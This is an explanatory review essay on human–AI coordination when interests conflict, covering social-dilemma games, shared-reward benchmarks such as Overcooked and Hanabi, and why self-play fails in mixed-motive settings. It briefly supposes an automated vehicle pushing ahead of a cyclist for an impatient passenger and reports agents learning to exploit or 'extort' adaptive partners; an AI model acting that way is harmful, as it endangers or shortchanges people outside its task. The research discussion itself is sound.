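# Human–AI Coordination When Interests Conflict

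## Common interest, mixed motives and social dilemmas

The field of human–AI coordination studies how people and AI systems act together when each one's outcome depends on what both do. Much of the research concerns teams in which a person and a machine work on one task and share one score. In many ordinary encounters, however, both sides gain something by cooperating, but each also wants something at the other's expense.

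*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) uses a driving example to show how game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on each other, applies to traffic. Two cars approach from opposite directions on a road narrowed by a broken-down truck. Both can fit through the gap if both slow down, but the drivers have to decide quickly and cannot tell each other what they intend. A driver who expects the other to slow down could keep up speed and push through, forcing the other to brake. If both drivers reason this way, both have to stop, and they get past each other later than if both had slowed down.

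If one of the cars is an automated vehicle, meaning that software drives it with no human in control, the gap is as wide as before and the same outcomes are possible. The vehicle gains nothing itself from arriving sooner, but when it loses time at the truck, so does its passenger, the person it is going to collect, or the firm that earns money by running it. The human driver therefore still faces another party with interests, even though that party isn't driving.

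It therefore matters whom a machine works for. A translation program serves the person who uses it, so its mistakes are faults rather than signs of a conflicting interest. Karpus and colleagues set such tools aside and study machines that work for someone else, as when a cyclist meets another person's automated vehicle in busy traffic. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They call coordination "vertical" when it is between a machine and the person it serves, whose wishes have priority, and "horizontal" when it is between several people whose wishes all count, with or without machines acting for them. A machine can serve its own user badly or pursue the wrong aim, but fixing that does not solve the horizontal problem. As Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, machines that are each faithful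 to their own users will still come into conflict if the users' interests diverge. For example, an automated vehicle might push ahead of a cyclist because it is faithfully serving an impatient passenger.

The parties' interests can diverge to very different degrees. In a common-interest game, all parties receive the same payoff from every outcome, so their only problem is to coordinate. Two drivers from one delivery firm would be playing such a game at the truck if both drove to keep the firm's total delay low. Interests are purely opposed at the other extreme, where whatever one party gains the other loses, as when a police car tries to block a getaway car. The two ordinary drivers are in a mixed-motive game, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both want to avoid a standstill, but each would like the other to slow down.

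Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents who want the same prize have no common interest in it if only one can have it. To have a common interest, they would need to win or lose it together. Even teammates in a sport usually care a little about who scores. Hammond and colleagues also think two automated vehicles on one road can come close enough to common interest, because a collision would harm both far more than a risky overtaking could benefit either. That seems right on an open road at speed, but at the truck a crash is unlikely, and the few seconds are most of what is at stake.

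Mixed motives are also the usual case in theory. If two players have two options each and only their rankings of the four outcomes matter, there are 144 different games, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

### Greed and fear

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, in money, points or seconds. A best response is the action that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each party's choice is a best response to the others', so no party gains by changing only its own choice, though the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

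Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had people play several such games for two cents a point with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In three of the games, both players choose simultaneously, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting means choosing the action that benefits or protects oneself but worsens the joint result. The players are Blue and Red, and each cell lists Blue's payoff first.

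| Prisoner's Dilemma | Red cooperates | Red defects |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cooperates | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| Blue defects | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

If Red cooperates, Blue gets 70 points for cooperating and 100 for defecting. If Red defects, Blue gets 0 for cooperating and 30 for defecting. Blue therefore gets 30 more points by defecting, whatever it believes Red will do, and the same is true for Red. In the only equilibrium, both defect and get 30 each, although they would get 70 each if both cooperated. Whatever Blue does, it wants Red to cooperate, but it has no way to bring that about within the game.

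Game theorists label the four payoffs R (the reward for cooperating together), P (the punishment for defecting together), T (the temptation, which goes to a player who defects against a cooperator) and S (the "sucker's payoff", which goes to that cooperator). Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, list what the payoffs must satisfy for the game to be a social dilemma:

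- R > P: cooperating together beats defecting together.
- R > S: cooperating together beats cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S: the pair earns more in total when both cooperate than when one takes advantage of the other. Otherwise they would do better by taking turns as the victim.
- T > R or P > S, or both: at least one reason to defect exists.

The condition T > R is called greed, and P > S is called fear. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which everyone does better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, but greed or fear gives each party a reason to defect. The terms describe payoffs, not emotions. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating, and fear as the amount a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting. In the table above, each is 30 points.

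Some social scientists define "social dilemma" more narrowly. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* follows Dawes in using the term only when each person does better by defecting, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this definition, but the next two games do not. The broader definition suits traffic better because what a driver should do often depends on what the other driver is about to do.

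| Chicken | Red cooperates | Red defects |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cooperates | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| Blue defects | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. If Red cooperates, Blue does best to defect, for 100 instead of 70. If Red defects, Blue does best to cooperate by yielding, for 20 instead of 0. The temptation to defect is as large as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players also have reason to fear the zero they get if nobody yields, but this pushes them towards cooperating, so the game contains greed but no fear in the technical sense. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, it has two equilibria, in each of which one player yields and the other does not. Both players want to end up in one of these equilibria, but they disagree about which.

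In Chicken, confidence that the other side will give way is a reason not to give way oneself. If Blue puts the chance that Red will cooperate at *p*, cooperating is worth 20 + 50*p* to Blue on average and defecting is worth 100*p*, so defecting is better once *p* passes 40 per cent. Similarly, a driver who feels certain that an automated vehicle will always brake does best by not yielding.

Karpus and colleagues present the encounter between the two drivers at the truck as a Prisoner's Dilemma. This requires a driver to prefer a standoff (P) to braking while the other drives through (S), which may not be the case. A driver who brakes loses a few seconds, whereas drivers in a standoff lose more time and also damage their cars if they stop too late. If a driver cares only about time and damage, S is better than P and the game is Chicken. It may still be a Prisoner's Dilemma for a driver who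 hates letting a bully through, because that driver may prefer P to S.

| Stag Hunt | Red cooperates | Red defects |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cooperates | 100, 100 | 0, 50 |
| Blue defects | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

The Stag Hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's, which Skyrms (2004) retells in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*. Hunters can catch a deer only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. If Red cooperates, Blue's best response is to cooperate, because leaving the hunt would reduce Blue's payoff from 100 to 50. If Red defects, Blue's best response is to defect, which earns 50 instead of nothing. The table therefore contains no greed, but it does contain 50 points of fear. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, 2018).

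Of the three games this is the nearest to a shared goal. One outcome is best for both players, and neither can do better than 100 by making the other worse off. Karpus and colleagues used that feature as a check in the 2021 experiments. Someone who defects against a cooperator here finishes ahead of the partner, by 50 to 0, but pays 50 points for the pleasure, so a participant who mainly wanted to beat the machine should still have defected. (Cooperation with machines and with people did not differ significantly in this game, though it did in the other two.)

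The Stag Hunt is still not a common-interest game, because a player who cooperates alone gets nothing while the other keeps 50. With these payoffs, Blue should cooperate only if Red is more likely than not to do the same. In Skyrms's own example, the hare is worth 3 and a share of the deer 4, so the chance of cooperation has to exceed three in four, and a hunter who thinks the partner is as likely to stay as to leave goes after the hare. The players would cooperate if they trusted each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma trust would not be enough, because a player who is sure of the other's cooperation still earns 30 points more by betraying it. The truck example is a poor Stag Hunt for the same reason, since the driver who pushes through gains something.

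So far the games have been one-shot, meaning that the players meet and choose only once. In repeated play the same parties meet again, and what one does today can affect what the other does tomorrow. Skyrms shows that repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Suppose the chance of another round is always 0.6, which makes 2.5 rounds on average, and there are only two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then never again. With the payoffs from the first table (his are smaller, but the pattern is the same), two conditional cooperators get 70 × 2.5 = 175 points each. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 100 in the first round and 30 in each of the 1.5 rounds expected after it, or 145 in all, while the cooperator gets 45. Two constant defectors get 75 each. A player therefore does better by cooperating with a conditional cooperator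 (175 against 145) and by defecting against a constant defector (75 against 45). Repetition has removed greed as a reason to defect, but not fear. With these payoffs, this requires the chance of another round to be above about 0.43.

Two strangers who meet at the truck are in a one-shot game, but a commuter who meets the same company's automated vehicles every morning is in something closer to a repeated game, at least if the company notices how the commuter behaves.

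### Machines as players

Unlike a person playing for money in an experiment, a machine has no payoffs until somebody supplies them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The designers choose the reward, so they decide what kind of game the agent is in. If they give all agents one common reward, the agents are a team. If each agent has its own reward, as in the model Xu and colleagues use, agents on the same streets can face a social dilemma.

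Such games run over many steps, so cooperation is a strategy rather than a single action. *Fairness over Equality (2026)* handles this with the idea of a sequential social dilemma. Researchers sort strategies into cooperative and defecting ones, fill in the payoff table with the rewards these produce in practice, and check the table against conditions like those above. The agents often learn by self-play, in which an AI agent trains by playing against or alongside copies of itself. Self-play needs no human players, but the agent gets used only to partners that play as it does.

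A language-model agent, by contrast, has learned from large amounts of text. It reads a description of the situation and answers with an action. It does not need to have been trained on the game in question, and its payoffs may be defined only by a sentence in its instructions. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024) is an early study of such models in these two-player dilemmas.

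### Failing to coordinate and failing to cooperate

Agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, and they demonstrated it with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on the American rule that drivers move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian rule to move to the left. Another model described road scenes to both copies, and each chose what to do. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Both copies in the specialised pair had the same task, and either rule would have worked if both had learned it.

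That is a failure to coordinate, because both sides want the same thing and miss it. In a failure to cooperate, each side holds out for more and both end up with less than they could have had. An onlooker may find the two hard to tell apart. If two cars stand nose to nose beside the truck, both drivers may have politely steered towards the same side, or neither may have been willing to slow down. The Stag Hunt lies between the two, because hunters who each settle for a hare out of caution miss the stag they both wanted.

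Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any result in a mixed-motive game that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 30 points each counts as conflict, but 100 for Blue and 0 for Red does not, because any change that helped Red would leave Blue worse off. The definition therefore identifies waste well but misses exploitation, which means defecting against a partner who is expected or known to cooperate. For example, a driver who pushes through because an automated vehicle is sure to brake is clearly exploiting it, even though little is wasted.

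Miscoordination and conflict also have different remedies. Parties with the same interests who can communicate can coordinate by having one announce a move and the rest follow, since nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. At the truck, each driver would like the other to believe "I'm not going to slow down" whether or not it is true. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect this of conflict, which may get worse as the systems become more capable, because it comes from the parties' conflicting goals.

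## How research on human–AI coordination came to assume a shared goal

Research on how people and AI systems work together has focused on miscoordination rather than conflict. Its standard models and tests give the person and the AI system the same score, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

Thirty years ago, a shared goal was not the obvious assumption. Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, divided artificial agents into those that work towards the same goal and those that are "self-motivated", each trying to maximise its own benefit. Her examples of self-motivated agents include planes from rival airlines sharing one airport, and programs that sell a firm's goods to people on the web. Dafoe and colleagues read the article as a call for research on mixed-motive cooperation as well as cooperation under pure common interest. Kraus's own thesis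 is more about method, recommending game theory for self-motivated agents that can follow agreed rules, and informal guides written for human negotiators for agents that have to deal with people.

Kraus also had a working example in Diplomat, a program that played Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and are free to break them. It negotiated with people in a restricted form of English. One of its rules of thumb was to seek deals that also benefited the other side, because a neglected partner might accept a better offer from someone else. Kraus reports that Diplomat had an advantage over its human negotiating partners. Diplomat was bargaining with people who had their own interests well before the current methods existed.

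The best-known later successes came in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are games of pure opposition. Dafoe and colleagues explain that two-player games of this kind attract researchers because the strategy that best protects a player against the worst the opponent can do is also an equilibrium strategy. This strategy can be found efficiently with a standard calculation and guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. By 2020, Dafoe and colleagues saw researchers who train several agents together turning towards games of pure common interest, such as Hanabi and Overcooked. They also saw some growth in mixed-motive work, but Hanabi and Overcooked became the usual tests for machines meant to work with people.

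Dafoe and colleagues also tried to measure which kinds of multi-agent problems were getting attention. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest, then looked at which of these papers other researchers cited. About 10–15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interest, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

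This is a count of citations rather than papers, and Dafoe and colleagues call the keywords a "rough proxy". It covers all multi-agent research, with or without human participants, so it doesn't measure human–AI studies specifically. It also points to the opposite imbalance from the one at issue here. Dafoe and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had paid too much attention to pure conflict and too little to *both* mixed motives and common interest, and they give no percentages for those two. More recently, Pant and Yu (2026) write in *Coopetition-Gym v1* that mixed-motive tests have had less systematic coverage than tests at either extreme. That is a judgement rather than a count, and they were launching a mixed-motive test platform when they made it. The models and tests themselves are better evidence.

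### One reward for everyone

The usual mathematical model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) defines it in the standard way. Each agent sees only part of the world's state and chooses an action based on what it has seen and done so far. The agents' actions, together with chance, determine the next state. All the agents then receive the same reward, *r*.

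A joint policy, written π, is the full set of rules by which the agents choose their actions. Its value is the total reward it can expect to collect:

*J*(π) = E[ *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … ]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The actions and observations are labeled by agent, but the reward isn't, because the agents are assumed to share a goal. If each agent had its own reward, each would have a separate *J*, and a policy could be good for one agent and bad for another.

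The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this changes. Suppose both players receive the sum of the two original payoffs:

| Each player receives the total | Red cooperates | Red defects |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cooperates | 140 | 100 |
| Blue defects | 100 | 60 |

Blue now does better by cooperating whatever Red does (140 rather than 100, or 100 rather than 60), and so does Red, so there is no longer a dilemma. The same happens in Chicken. In the Stag Hunt, the totals are 200 if both hunt the stag, 100 if both go after hares and 50 if they choose differently, so there are still two equilibria and the hunters can still fail to coordinate. A common reward therefore removes greed but not the coordination problem. However, designers can change payoffs this way only for machines. People keep their original payoffs, which is why agents trained for teams can do badly once interests conflict.

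A second model, the assistance game, makes the assumption explicit. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine act in the same world, and the machine's reward is by definition the person's reward, but only the person knows what they want. The machine has to work this out, for example by watching what the person does, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach it. An automated vehicle and its passenger fit this model quite well, because the passenger knows whether they are in a hurry and the vehicle has to find out. But the driver coming the other way at the broken-down truck is not a player in the game, which can include them only as part of the environment.

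### Soup and fireworks

Carroll and colleagues adapted the video game Overcooked for this research in 2019. Two cooks put ingredients in a pot, fetch a dish, fill it and deliver it, and the team earns points for each delivery. The kitchens are deliberately cramped. In one, the cooks circle a narrow ring and get in each other's way. In another, a counter separates them, so neither can finish a dish alone.

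Two cooks who meet head-on in a corridor are in much the same position as the two cars at the truck, because one has to back up. But both cooks lose the same number of points whichever one does, so neither has a reason to prefer that it be the other. They only have to avoid both backing up or both pushing on.

At about the same time, Bard and colleagues proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a challenge for AI. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and together they have to build a stack from one to five in each of five colours. A player can spend a turn giving a limited hint about someone else's hand. A perfect game scores 25 for the team. In the version Dizdarević and colleagues use, three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. Good play depends on conventions about what hints mean, which are easy to establish with a regular partner but hard to guess with a stranger.

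In both games the score measures how well the pair did as a team, but not how the two players divided the burdens and benefits. In the Chicken table, if Blue always yields, Blue gets 20 points per round and Red gets 100. If the players take turns yielding, they average 60 each. Both pairs total 120 per round, so a common score would rate them as equally good, even though Blue does much worse in the first. A researcher studying exploitation could not detect it from such a score.

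Experiments with people have the same structure. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested an agent called TALENTS on a harder version of Overcooked, with 119 people recruited online. Each person played three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent, and received $7 plus up to $3 depending on performance. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed, recorded the team's score, and asked participants about workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction. TALENTS achieved significantly higher team scores than both agents it was compared with, and participants trusted it more than they trusted one of the two.

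In such a study, a participant who trusts the partner is trusting only its competence, because the partner gains nothing by letting the participant down. A driver who trusts an oncoming car to slow down is also relying on it not to take advantage.

### The assumption in recent work

Research since around 2020 has made the partners more varied and the conditions harder, but it has kept the common reward.

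TALENTS, for example, learns from recorded games to sort ways of playing into types and practises a response to each type. With a new partner, it checks which type best predicts their next move, and it can switch to another type mid-game if the partner changes strategy. It infers how the partner does the job but doesn't need to infer whether the partner wants the job done, because both receive the team's reward.

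In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a varied set of practice partners by penalizing them for going near certain places, so that they learn to do the task by odd routes. They then train the main agent with those partners and with copies of itself. They tested the main agent with 40 people in 60-second Overcooked games, measuring the score, collisions per delivery and how fluent the teamwork felt. The main agent had the highest score in all five kitchens. The practice partners can be awkward to work with, but only because of their habits, not because they would get more out of the game that way.

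*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is about an agent that sees only a small area around itself and has to guess where its partner has gone and what the partner will do next. "Intention" in the title means this position and these actions. In the study, 66 people each played with three anonymous agents; they scored highest with the new agent and most often ranked it first. The study also uses a mining game from Melting Pot, a large collection that includes many environments with conflicting interests, but Yang and colleagues describe this game as having a cooperative objective.

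Two other projects do without live participants. Dizdarević and colleagues wanted a cheap and repeatable substitute for human Hanabi players. They trained bots to imitate 147,621 games played by people on a website, then had the bots practise with copies of themselves while penalising them for departing from human style. Each entrant to the challenge plays 1,000 games with these bots. This is a sensible way to avoid recruiting people for every test, but the people whose games trained the bots were all working towards a score they shared with their partners. Their games include many misunderstandings, but no player stood to gain from a partner's loss.

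*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports striking progress on zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner never met in training, with no time to practise together. Instead of training an agent over millions of games, the researchers gave a language model the rules and two hours to write and test a program that plays the game. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a revised version of the game Overcooked, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 172 points with copies of themselves but only 36 with agents from separate training runs. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 with copies of themselves and 191 with separately written programs. In Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1, given a written description of the conventions some people use, wrote programs that averaged 20.25 points with a bot that follows those conventions,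 compared with the bot's average of 21.05 with itself.

More capable general-purpose models have thus solved some coordination problems that had seemed to need new algorithms. But every game in the study has a shared reward, and the task description given to the language model includes this fact. Chirra and colleagues say that they focus on fully cooperative settings, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world. The warning is needed because they also list autonomous driving among the applications of this research.

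These five papers are only a sample of the field, but they include its main kinds of work, from new training methods to new tests. In all five, everyone shares the same reward.

### Why researchers assume it, and when they are right

Researchers assumed a shared goal in large part because it makes agents easier to compare. If one agent's teams average 18 points in Hanabi and another's average 20, the second agent is better. When players have separate payoffs, researchers have to decide whether 100 for one and 20 for the other is better or worse than 60 each. That depends on a view of fairness, which most engineers would rather not have to defend in order to publish a training method.

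Shared rewards also make training simpler. Any change in behaviour that raises one agent's reward raises everyone's, so all the agents can improve in the same direction. Pant and Yu point out that both extremes have tidy mathematics: a fully cooperative problem reduces to finding the best joint policy, and a fully competitive one to guarding against the worst case. Neither shortcut works in between, where an agent's best policy still depends on what its partners do. (Tidy doesn't mean easy. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that no efficient general method for solving a Dec-POMDP exactly can exist, even for two agents.)

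The most defensible reason for assuming a shared goal is that many machines, like the translation program mentioned earlier, exist to serve their users, so a common reward describes their purpose. Dafoe and colleagues agree that a person and a machine have pure common interest when the machine's preferences match what the person intends. They call this an edge case in the space of cooperation problems, which is true mathematically, but it may well cover most of the time people spend with machines.

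Assuming a shared goal also helps researchers isolate one difficulty at a time. Kang and colleagues use a task in which four agents start from the same square and have to reach four different destinations. Agents trained by ordinary self-play score 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from separate training runs. The agents' interests don't conflict in this task, so the whole loss comes from incompatible habits. If their interests did conflict, the cause of the loss would be much harder to identify. Agents with conflicting interests also still need to coordinate. For example, two drivers who are both willing to take turns have to work out whose turn it is.

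The assumption of a shared goal is correct when everyone whose interests matter is on the team, or when their interests differ too little to affect what anyone does. This is usually true of a vehicle and its passenger. It is also usually true of a warehouse worker and a robot that work for the same firm, unless the firm pays the worker by the parcel and the robot takes the easy parcels. Applying results from such teams to encounters with outsiders is a mistake, and it is easy to make in driving because the same vehicle interacts with both its passenger and strangers on the road.

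### Where researchers do study conflict

Most research on conflicting interests comes from outside human–AI coordination, mainly from experimental economics and psychology. In these experiments, people play games like the Prisoner's Dilemma for real money, sometimes with a computer as the other player. The computer often follows a simple script, such as copying whatever the person did last, so the experimenter knows exactly how it will respond to each participant and can change one rule at a time. But such a script doesn't learn, and someone has to write it for one small game. Experiments with scripted players show how people respond to a certain pattern of behaviour, but not whether a machine that learns from its own rewards would ever arrive at that pattern.

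Computer scientists have studied how agents learn to cooperate, but without human players. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, had pairs of learning agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, each starting with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating. Left alone, they tended to learn to defect. He then added a planning program that gives out extra rewards and punishments, based on its predictions of how the two players will adjust. With this planner, the players learned to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after he switched it off, but in others they needed it permanently. A planner that can punish both players might work for a fleet of machines under one owner, but games between programs cannot show whether people would tolerate it or find ways round it.

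Each of these literatures therefore lacks something that another has. Studies with scripted machines put real people in real conflict, but the machines don't learn. Studies of learning agents in social dilemmas involve conflict but leave out people. The Overcooked studies pair people with learning machines, often with money at stake, but their interests don't conflict. All three tend to miss cases like that of the automated vehicle at the truck, where a trained machine with interests to look after faces a person with different ones. Exceptions include a study in which people played a social dilemma called Coins with trained agents. Diplomat was an early exception, though it relied on hand-written rules.

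Newer test platforms have started to cover situations between pure cooperation and pure competition, at least for machines. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests AI models that process both images and text, includes three mixed-motive games alongside four competitive games and three cooperative ones, including Hanabi and Overcooked. Pant and Yu released Coopetition-Gym in May 2026, naming it after "coopetition", a business term for firms that cooperate to create value and compete over how to divide it. In each of its twenty environments, researchers can set the reward to private, fully cooperative, or an intermediate "integrated" setting that accounts for how much the agents depend on each other.

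This switch lets researchers vary whether the agents share a goal. They can then check whether the method that performs best with a common reward still does so when each agent pursues its own. Pant and Yu ran 16 learning algorithms in every environment under every setting. They also matched four environments to real business relationships, including Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD screens.

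But all 126 players are programs: 16 learning algorithms, seven reference strategies from game theory, two rules of thumb and 101 policies that each cooperate at a fixed level. The business cases use firms' records, which provide a check on whether the payoffs are realistic. The records don't show how a person would behave when playing against one of these programs, or whether the algorithm that does best against the other programs would do well against someone who had noticed that it always gives way.

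## Why training methods built for teams fail when payoffs differ

Self-play is the usual way to train an agent when no human partner is available. It has produced champions in zero-sum games and, in games with a shared score, competent teammates that tend to work best with the partners they trained with. It works much less well when each side wants the other to give way, because an agent can then learn everything about its partner and still do badly.

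### What self-play finds in each kind of game

Suppose a getaway driver has to leave town by the north road or the south road, and the police can block only one. The driver's equilibrium strategy is to choose by tossing a coin, which gives a one-half chance of escape whatever the police do. Some two-player zero-sum games have several equilibria, but if each side plays its strategy from a different one, the two strategies still form an equilibrium with the same average result. It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds.

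Self-play keeps producing winning programs in such games. Ataraxos, a program for the hidden-piece board game Stratego, learned from 163 million games against itself. It then beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one, with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

In common-interest games, it matters which equilibrium self-play finds, because copies of one agent settle on a convention and nothing pushes them towards the one that people use. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Agents that invent a language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English, and more computing power would not help, because their language already works between copies. Hanabi and Overcooked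 agents fail with strangers for the same reason. But once an agent has learned its partner's convention, both gain if it follows it, so adapting to the partner is the right thing to train.

In a mixed-motive game, an agent that knows its partner's convention must still decide whether to accept it. An automated vehicle may correctly learn that a certain driver always pushes through at the broken-down truck. Its best response is to brake, but its passenger would be better off if the driver had a different habit. Game theorists use the term *equilibrium selection* for the question of which equilibrium the players end up in. Teammates can settle it by exchanging information, but parties with conflicting interests also prefer different equilibria.

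### The dispute in Chicken

In the Chicken game from earlier, each player gets 70 if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. Here are five ways to play the game repeatedly.

| Way of playing | Blue's average | Red's average | How often neither yields | Gain from deviating alone in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red always yields, Blue never | 100 | 20 | never | none |
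| Blue always yields, Red never | 20 | 100 | never | none |
| Each yields at random, 40% of the time | 40 | 40 | 36% | none |
| They take turns yielding | 60 | 60 | never | none |
| Both always yield | 70 | 70 | never | 30 |

In the random equilibrium, each side yields 40 per cent of the time, which is the threshold worked out earlier. Blue is willing to choose at random only when Red yields at this rate, because yielding and pushing are then each worth 40 to Blue. The same holds for Red. Both push in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of encounters, which causes most of the waste.

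Taking turns is better for both players. Each round is then one of the two lopsided equilibria, so a player who refused to yield when its turn came would get nothing instead of 20 points. A temporary traffic light at the truck would do the same for strangers. Without a light, the players have to agree on whose turn comes first, and each has to settle for an average of 60 when it might hope for 100. If both always yielded, they would get 70 each, but either could then gain 30 by pushing.

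An agent trained by self-play will probably use any available label to decide who yields, such as which car is going uphill. Suppose one agent has learned that the uphill car yields, and another, trained separately, has learned that the downhill car yields. When they meet, half the time both yield and get 70, and half the time both push and get nothing. They average 35, compared with 60 when an agent meets a copy of itself. This is an ordinary clash of conventions, but if one agent mostly descends the hill and the other mostly climbs it, each also benefits from having its own rule adopted.

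Identical learners can do even worse if they have no label to use. Suppose two copies start with the same beliefs, and each pushes whenever its partner has yielded in more than 40 per cent of past encounters. They will make the same choice every time. Over time, each yields in about 40 per cent of encounters, as in the random equilibrium, but they always yield together, so they average 0.4 × 70 = 28 points.

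The zero-sum method of guarding against the worst case doesn't help either. In Chicken, an agent that pushes may get nothing, while one that yields gets at least 20. The cautious policy is therefore to yield every time, which is what an aggressive partner wants.

### Adapting and insisting

An adaptive agent estimates how its partner behaves and plays the best response. Against a partner who never yields, the agent gets 20 by yielding and nothing by holding out, so it yields and the partner gets 100. The agent's estimate and arithmetic are correct, but it treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, when the partner holds out because the agent gives in.

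The partner does lose points at first by doing this. Suppose a vehicle starts with a record of ten encounters, in seven of which a commuter yielded, and it pushes as long as the commuter's rate of yielding stays above 40 per cent. The commuter then stops yielding for good. After eight standoffs, the commuter has yielded in seven of 18 encounters, or 39 per cent, and the vehicle starts braking. If taking turns would have earned the commuter 60 points per encounter, the commuter gives up 480 points in the eight standoffs. Each later encounter earns the commuter 40 points more than taking turns would, so the commuter is ahead after the twentieth encounter since the decision to stop yielding.

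A vehicle that learned faster would give in sooner. If it considered only the last encounter, it would yield after one standoff, and the commuter would make up the loss in two more meetings. Quick adaptation is an improvement in a kitchen with a shared score, and researchers rightly reward agents such as TALENTS for it, but in Chicken it reduces how much a bully loses before the other player gives in.

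An agent that never adapts has the opposite weakness. If it always pushes, it gets a payoff of 100 from drivers who yield and nothing from those who don't. Its average payoff may be high in a large population where most drivers yield, but if it keeps meeting one driver who also refuses to yield, the two will reach a standoff every morning. Two vehicles running this same software would never get past each other.

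Some researchers train an agent to take account of how its opponent learns. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes two such methods. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that learned independently ended up always defecting. Agents trained with a method called LOLA, which calculates how an agent's actions will change the opponent's next learning step, instead found tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates first and defects only after the other side has. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, also discovered "extortion", in which the opponent does better by cooperating more but the extorter takes the larger share of the gain. An ordinary adaptive learner ends up accepting that arrangement because each small step towards it improves its own payoff. So a program, and not only a cunning human, can learn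 to exploit an adaptive agent through trial and error.

### The value of committing first

So far both players have chosen at the same time. If Blue moves first and Red can see the move, the dispute is settled because Blue will push. Red's best response to a push is to yield, which gives Blue 100. If Blue yielded, Red's best response would be to push, and Blue would get only 20.

Moving first has this value only in some games. The getaway driver who lets the police see which road he has chosen gets caught. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who visibly sets off after the stag brings the other along, and both get 100 points, so neither cares who goes first. In Chicken, going first is worth 80 points more than going second, and those points come from the other player.

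A player can get the same advantage without moving first by making it impossible to yield later. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in plain view of the oncoming car. This works only if the other driver sees it, believes it, and still has time to swerve. If both drivers do it, neither can swerve and they crash.

Programmers can commit a machine to a rule in advance, and a company can publish that rule, but some rules commit the machine to yielding. If a vehicle must brake whenever a collision threatens, any driver who knows about the rule can act as the first mover. Few people would want the rule removed, so the designers of such vehicles start from a weak bargaining position that better learning alone will not fix.

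### Diplomacy with human players

Most of what researchers know about trained agents among people with conflicting interests comes from Diplomacy, the game of alliances that Kraus's program played decades ago. Each of the seven players starts with three or four of the map's 34 supply centres, which are territories, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and most attacks need support. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

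The seven scores always add up to the same total, so the game as a whole is zero-sum, but the motives between any two players are mixed. Two neighbours can gain together at the expense of the other five, yet each would like the other to take the risks and leave its own border open.

#### Agents trained from scratch

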